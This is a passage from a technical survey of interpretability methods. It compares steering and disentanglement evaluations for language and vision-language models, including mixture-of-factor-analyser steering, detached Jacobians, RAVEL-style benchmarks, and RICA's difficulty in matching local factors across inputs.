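Instead of adding a direction, Shafran and colleagues steer by moving an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ,

where α is between 0 and 1. They gave each model the prompt "I think that" and generated text at many strengths. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the intended concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of the two scores gave the result.

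In Gemma, the mixture's median score was roughly double that of the sparse autoencoders. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, but not higher at layer 8. Mentioning the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns its directions from labelled examples. The mixture scored higher because its text expressed the concept more strongly, though the text was often slightly less fluent. At Gemma's layer 18, for instance, fluency averaged about 0.86 for the largest mixture and 1.00 for the sparse autoencoder. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

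The centres worked better as points to move an activation towards than as directions to add to it. When Shafran and colleagues added a multiple of a centre instead of moving towards it, the average score for the largest mixture fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

This kind of steering doesn't isolate a factor of variation. With α at 0.5, the new activation keeps only half of the old one, and the other half adds everything typical of the region. Adding a loading comes closer to changing one property alone, but the evidence for the loadings consists of examples, such as the film genres, rather than a scored test.

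### How this differs from RICA

Both methods describe variation around a base, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | RICA | Mixture of factor analysers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Any data point one chooses | The centre of a fitted region, shared by many activations |
| Space | The encoder's inputs | The activations at one layer |
| Factor | One direction, followed along a shortest path | A subspace of about ten directions with arbitrary axes, plus the choice of region |
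| Distance | The encoder's Jacobian at the base point | Ordinary distance, with no use of the network's Jacobian |
| Curvature | Enters through the Ricci term | Absent, since every region is flat |
| Density | The density of the inputs, which has to be known | A density of the activations, learned from samples |
| Tested on | Artificial data with exact formulas | Real language models |

Unlike RICA, the mixture provides a density with simple second derivatives. Deep inside one region, where the other regions contribute almost nothing, the log density is −½(x − μₖ)ᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ) plus a constant, and its matrix of second derivatives is −Cₖ⁻¹. As in the earlier Gaussian examples, Cunningham's method with ordinary distance as the metric would return the region's principal axes, the eigenvectors of Cₖ. This would settle which axes to use if ordinary distances between activations are meaningful.

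Local analysis can give a very different result between regions than within one. For example, if two equally common regions on a line are centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 1, the second derivative of the log density is about −1 at either centre but +3 halfway between them. It measures the spread within a region at the centres, but mostly reflects the distance between the regions at the midpoint.

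Combining the learned density with a pullback metric from the model's later layers would reintroduce curvature, along with most of the computation it requires. Shafran and colleagues didn't attempt this. They first find how activations vary in practice, and only then use interventions to test how the network responds to that variation.

### Regions that contain both images and text

A vision-language model processes image patches and text tokens in the same layers, so a patch showing a polar bear and the words "polar bear" could end up in the same region. To test this, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, fitted mixtures of factor analysers to activations from two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. At each of three layers, they fitted 8,192 regions with ten loadings each, using equal numbers of image and text activations from each picture and its caption. They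 called a region mixed if neither images nor text made up 80 per cent of its activations.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

The number of mixed regions follows a different pattern in each model. LLaVA receives image information only at its input and combines images and text gradually. Qwen3-VL also receives image information at several early layers, which may explain why its number of mixed regions peaks there. Both patterns held when Kachko and colleagues changed the 80 per cent threshold, and LLaVA's also held with different numbers of regions and loadings. Mixed regions make up less than 6 per cent of the total even at their peak, so nearly all regions belong mainly to images or mainly to text.

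Some of the regions that mix images and text have a clear subject, such as rocket launches in LLaVA and polar bears in Qwen3-VL. Another mixed region in Qwen3-VL has the label "the token so", which shows that these regions don't always represent a visual concept.

Steering worked across images and text. At LLaVA's layer 8, moving image activations towards the centres of image regions gave a median score of 1.31 out of 2, and moving them towards text regions gave 1.24. On the image-region test, a sparse autoencoder designed for vision-language models scored 0.23, and a method that adds the difference between average activations with and without a concept scored 0.09. The comparison with this last method is uneven, because Kachko and colleagues computed the differences from sentences but added them to image activations.

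Forty people also rated 80 of the generated texts. The median rating was 1.64 for the mixture, 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt, and about 0.3 for each of the other two methods. In LLaVA, prompting did slightly better. Steering was much less reliable at late layers, where changing only the image activations had little effect. Kachko and colleagues suspect that the model has moved the image information elsewhere by then.

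The local coordinates also helped to match images with words. For 1,000 object classes, Kachko and colleagues took a photograph of each object and a picture of its written name, then searched for the closest match in layer 27 of Qwen3-VL. Matches based on raw activations were correct 14.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 48.6 per cent when they described each activation by its regions and its position within them. LLaVA's accuracy stayed below 5 per cent, so the local coordinates couldn't supply a correspondence that its activations lacked.

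### Linear readings at a single input

Another kind of local analysis uses the network's Jacobian and needs no density. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes a language model's output for one text as an exact matrix calculation on the text's token embeddings. The method fixes the network's nonlinear parts at their values for that text and differentiates the rest. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian.

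Many language models use the function x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 1, the sigmoid and the output are both 0.731. Golden's method, the detached Jacobian, fixes the sigmoid at 0.731 and multiplies x by it, which reproduces the output exactly. The ordinary derivative at this point is 0.928. When x rises to 1.1, the true output is 0.825, the ordinary derivative predicts 0.824, and the detached Jacobian predicts 0.804. The detached Jacobian is therefore worse at predicting the effect of changing the input, which matters here because a factor of variation describes a change.

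Golden tested models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and reproduced their output vectors with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision. The matrices had few important directions, and many of these corresponded to recognisable words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions included "most", which was the model's most likely next word, and terms related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

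The near-perfect match is limited evidence about how the network works. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) also turns x into y exactly, and it can be written down without knowing how the network computes y. Golden's matrices are worth examining because they follow the network's own calculation with some parts held fixed, so their value depends on whether it is sensible to fix those parts. As Golden points out, the match holds only at the given input, not near it, and every new text needs a new calculation.

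The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and others introduced in 2026, uses many base points instead of one. As *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains, it averages the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the final one over many tokens, then translates the result into words. This gives one reading that applies everywhere, but averaging can hide a property whose direction changes from point to point. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, so the seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero. Their average therefore contains no "next day" direction, even though each day has a clear one.

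## What do separated factors let an interpreter do, and how is that tested?

Suppose someone finds a direction in an encoder and calls it "lamp". They might mean that the lamp varies independently of everything else in the data, that the encoder represents the lamp separately, or that later computation uses the lamp separately. Any of these can be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence, but researchers often treat them as the same claim.

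### Independence, representation and use

Independence is a property of the data, so we can test it without an encoder. With labels for lamp and paint, we check whether dark mugs appear under bright lamps more often than light mugs do. Without labels, we need the density or enough samples to estimate it.

Separate representation is a property of the encoder. Researchers test for it by changing one factor in the input and seeing which components of the embedding change, or by using probes and scores that relate components to labels. Factors can be represented separately even when they are dependent in the data. For example, the encoder h represents lamp and paint separately even when the photographer favours bright lamps for dark mugs. The raw pixels mix lamp and paint even when the two are independent.

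Whether factors are used separately depends on what comes after the embedding. Suppose a classifier receives lamp and paint from h and labels a mug dark when their product is below 0.6. The encoder separates the two factors, but the classifier multiplies them again, so the effect of the paint depends on the lamp. A probe on the embedding can't detect this. We have to change one component of the embedding, keep the other fixed and see what happens to the label.

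Language models also represent properties that later layers don't use in any simple way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of binary concepts. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output, and steering them had no effect. A measure of this alignment correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model.

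On its own, a local factor from RICA supports only a weak form of independence, up to second order at the base point. It is little evidence that the model represents the factors separately, because RICA returns perpendicular directions for any encoder, including one with random weights. It is also no evidence that the model uses them separately, because the pullback metric measures only changes in the embedding. If we computed the metric from the model's final output instead, small steps along different factors would move the output at right angles, but this would again be true by construction. To support either claim, we also need labels or an intervention.

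### A test with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, set the dependence in the data themselves and then measured representation and use separately. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that labels each sentence for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
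- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, positive, and about science. Including more sentences that were both positive and about science raised the correlation between those two concepts in steps from 0 to 1. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlations.

They ran the sentences through two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. Three of them (ReLU, Top-K and SpADE) are based on different assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activation space. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder, is trained on the difference between two sentences' activations. They compared these with supervised linear probes, the raw activations, an untrained autoencoder and public autoencoders trained on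 ordinary text.

The representation score is calculated by finding the feature (one component of an autoencoder's output) whose activity correlates best with each concept value, such as "science", and averaging those correlations. Probes scored highest until the correlation between "science" and "positive" in the training data reached 0.9, and the shift and Top-K autoencoders generally did best among the methods without labels. The probes' scores held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5, and the shift autoencoder's score held steady even at 1. However, "science" and "positive" together make up only about 15 per cent of the average, so the score could stay steady even if those two values were represented somewhat less well.

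A second set of scores helps explain why the correlations were far from perfect. A feature's disentanglement score is 1 if it helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. A concept's completeness score is high if a single feature is enough to predict it. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement but low on completeness, which means most features responded to one concept, but each concept was split over many features. With most of the autoencoders, a probe needed about ten features to come close to its best performance.

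From these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might fail to change its concept but would rarely change a different one. They tested this by setting the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest activity in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. They define a feature's selectivity as

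|change in its own value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|.

Independence uses the same numerator but divides by the changes that other concepts' features cause in this value. The table gives the averages.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
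| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering usually changed the intended concept, but it also changed others. Selectivity divides the intended change by the sum of seven to nine unintended ones, so a feature that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average unintended change is 38 to 49 per cent as large as the intended one. At 0.84, the best average in the table, it is 13 to 17 per cent. A few individual features had higher selectivities, up to 1.29.

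Correlated training data don't explain the spillover, since selectivity was sometimes higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1. The method of choosing features doesn't explain it either, because selectivity was slightly lower when Mueller and colleagues chose the features with the strongest computed effect on the concept.

They also checked whether features interfere with one another. Suppose steering "science" raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1 and steering "positive" raises them by 3. If the features don't interact, steering both should raise them by 4. Such predictions matched the results with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case, so the effects of two features can add up even though each feature changes several concepts. The match is less informative for the shift autoencoders because they work on the final layer, where the probe is also applied. Steering adds a vector there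 and the probe is linear, so the effects have to add up.

A feature can respond to one concept and still change several, because detecting a property and changing it may require different directions. The earlier encoder outputs ℓ + r and r. Subtracting the second output from the first gives the lamp exactly, so the direction (1, −1) detects the lamp. But adding (1, −1) to the embedding raises the lamp by 2 and lowers the paint by 1. To change only the lamp, we have to add (1, 0). A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for detecting a feature and for adding it back, and a disentanglement score measures only the detection.

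The experiment covers four simple concepts, two small models and sentences produced from a grammar, and it measures probe readings rather than the text the models generate. Setting a feature to five times its highest normal activity may also exaggerate the spillover. These limitations don't justify the inference that Mueller and colleagues set out to test, because good representation scores didn't predict selective steering even in this simple setting.

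### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, uses facts to test whether an interpretability method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes include its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

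Suppose a method is used to identify the part of an activation that holds a city's continent. To test the result, researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but replace that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". With the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes correctly, the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average.

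Huang and colleagues applied several methods to Llama2-7B, an open language model. The scores are percentages, and each method had to generalise to either entities or prompts it hadn't seen in training.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
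| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DBM trained on both goals | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS trained on both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the target but would not disturb anything else either. By that standard, principal component analysis and the sparse autoencoder achieved nothing useful. DBM and DAS, which learn from examples of the desired answers, did better, especially when their training also penalised changes to other attributes.

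Some attributes were hard to separate whichever supervised method was used. Country was hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude, but language could be separated from continent. The difficulty may come from the model rather than the methods. The model may store country and language in the same subspace, or it may store them separately and work out the language from the country in a later layer. In the second case, changing the country of Paris to Japan could also change the model's answer about its language to "Japanese". The score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

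*MIB* (2025) later applied the same test to Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, with country, continent and language as the factors. DAS again did best. Selecting sparse autoencoder features gave average scores 1 to 4 points lower than selecting the activation's ordinary components. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted the test to compare sparse autoencoders with one another.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how far to trust that version. Over five runs on the same autoencoder, the combined score averaged 0.706 and varied so little that a difference of 0.004 between two autoencoders would be meaningful. The Cause score alone was much noisier and needed a difference of 0.075. A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin couldn't check this one against a right answer because the test requires a real language model, whose true features are unknown.

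*C²R* (2026) used the RAVEL benchmark to evaluate a training constraint meant to reduce the splitting of concepts across several features. Splitting fell, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same, so gathering a concept into fewer features may not be enough to let an interpreter control it separately from other concepts.

### What local factors could offer

All of these tests apply one feature or subspace to every input. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the effect of steering can vary substantially with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggests that the response depends on a geometry specific to each input, so the same vector can work on one text and fail on a similar one. According to that paper, this geometry can't be observed directly because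 the true concept directions are unknown. If the hypothesis is even roughly right, that is a reason to analyse inputs one at a time.

Local factors let an interpreter describe what an encoder distinguishes at a given input. If an encoder returns the two pixels unchanged, raising the paint by 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.2 when the lamp is at 2, but by only 0.1 when the lamp is at 1. The encoder distinguishes paints better in bright photographs, and a single "paint" direction with a fixed length would not show this. Researchers have done part of this analysis on real models. Bond and colleagues measured which changes most affect a vision model's output at an image, and Shafran and colleagues described directions of variation within regions of a language model's activations. RICA has no results on a trained encoder.

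Another use is to compare two encoders on the same input. Suppose lamp and paint follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1. One encoder outputs (ℓ, r) and the other (ℓ, 4r). RICA finds the lamp and paint directions for both, but the eigenvalues differ:

| Encoder | Lamp eigenvalue | Paint eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (ℓ, r) | −25 | −100 |
| (ℓ, 4r) | −25 | −6.25 |

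The data are the same, so the difference comes from the encoders. A change of paint is four times as long under the second encoder, which divides the eigenvalue by 16. As before, this matters only if the embedding's units are meaningful. Chung and Kim have compared how many directions real encoders respond to at individual images, but not which directions those are.

Local factors could also explain a single decision without a decoder. Suppose a classifier computes the score 10(0.8 − x₁), where x₁ is the mug pixel, and calls the mug dark if the score is positive. For the photograph (0.75, 1.5), the score is 0.5, so the classifier answers "dark". The dot products of the score's gradient, (−10, 0), with the lamp and paint arrows are −5 per unit of lamp and −15 per unit of paint. With the same standard deviations as before, a typical change in the lamp moves the score by 1, and one in the paint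 moves it by 1.5. The decision therefore depends on the lighting about two-thirds as much as on the mug's paint.

We can check this by following the lamp's geodesic from 1.5 to 1.7. The mug pixel rises to 0.85, the score falls to −0.5, and the classifier labels the same mug as light. Leemann and colleagues wanted to explain such mistakes, like the traffic light at night, but with directions that apply to all images. Using RICA this way is only a proposal, and Cunningham leaves open whether local factors will help interpret pretrained models at all.

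### Do directions at different inputs have the same name?

Most questions people have about an encoder concern its behaviour across many inputs, such as whether it generally confuses lighting with colour. But RICA returns a separate list of unnamed directions at each base point. To combine these lists into a general statement, we need to know which directions in one correspond to which in another.

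Sorting by eigenvalue doesn't solve this. Suppose an encoder returns lamp and paint, both measured from their averages in the embedding's units. They are fully independent. The paint is normally distributed with variance 4, so its eigenvalue is −0.25 everywhere. The lamp follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, and its eigenvalue shrinks towards zero as we move away from the average:

| Lamp value | Lamp eigenvalue | Paint eigenvalue | More negative |
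|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | Lamp |
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.25 | Lamp |
| 1.76 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Neither |
| 3 | −0.09 | −0.25 | Paint |

If we call the direction with the most negative eigenvalue "factor 1" at every point, factor 1 corresponds to the lamp at the start of this path and the paint at the end. Where the eigenvalues cross, RICA can't separate the lamp from the paint.

We can match directions along the path by moving in small steps and pairing each direction with the closest one at the next point. This works in the example if we skip the crossing itself, because the lamp direction never turns. But the method can fail if lamp and paint are even slightly dependent. If the mixed second derivative is 0.01 along the whole path and everything else is unchanged, the eigenvalues come close without meeting. The two directions turn quickly near 1.76, and by the end each has turned by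 84 degrees.

With steps of 0.1, we follow this turn and end up calling the paint "lamp", while steps of 1 jump over it and keep the right names. The smaller steps give the wrong answer here, even though smaller steps normally make a numerical method more accurate. For a real encoder, we wouldn't know which step size to trust.

Matching along a path also requires a way to carry a direction from one point to the next, and on a curved space the result can depend on the route. For example, if an arrow is carried from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and back to the pole, without ever turning relative to the surface, it ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. Cunningham doesn't try to match factors between points.

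We can avoid choosing a route by comparing how the directions move the embedding. If v is a factor at one photograph and J is the encoder's Jacobian there, then Jv is the resulting movement of the embedding, and movements from different photographs belong to the same vector space. This works well for an encoder that gives the lamp one fixed direction, but it fails for a property that follows a curve, such as the day of the week in Llama's activations. It also can't match directions that leave the embedding unchanged.

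A more laborious reply is to name each factor by its effects. We would follow the factor a short way, measure how much each property on a list changes, and name the factor after the property that changes most. This is in effect Mueller and colleagues' steering test, run at each base point with changes to the input instead of the activations. It would also show when a factor changes several properties, so that no single name fits it. But it needs labels or a reliable judge, and it can't name a property that isn't on the list.

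Cunningham suggests a more ambitious solution in one sentence on future work, building global interpretations that agree with RICA's factors around each point, but gives no method for doing so. A sparse autoencoder could supply the global features, and each local factor would take the name of the global feature whose direction it matched. Matthes and colleagues prove that the pairing of factors can't switch along a path, but their proof relies on assumptions that RICA doesn't make, and RICA's directions do switch in the lamp and paint example.
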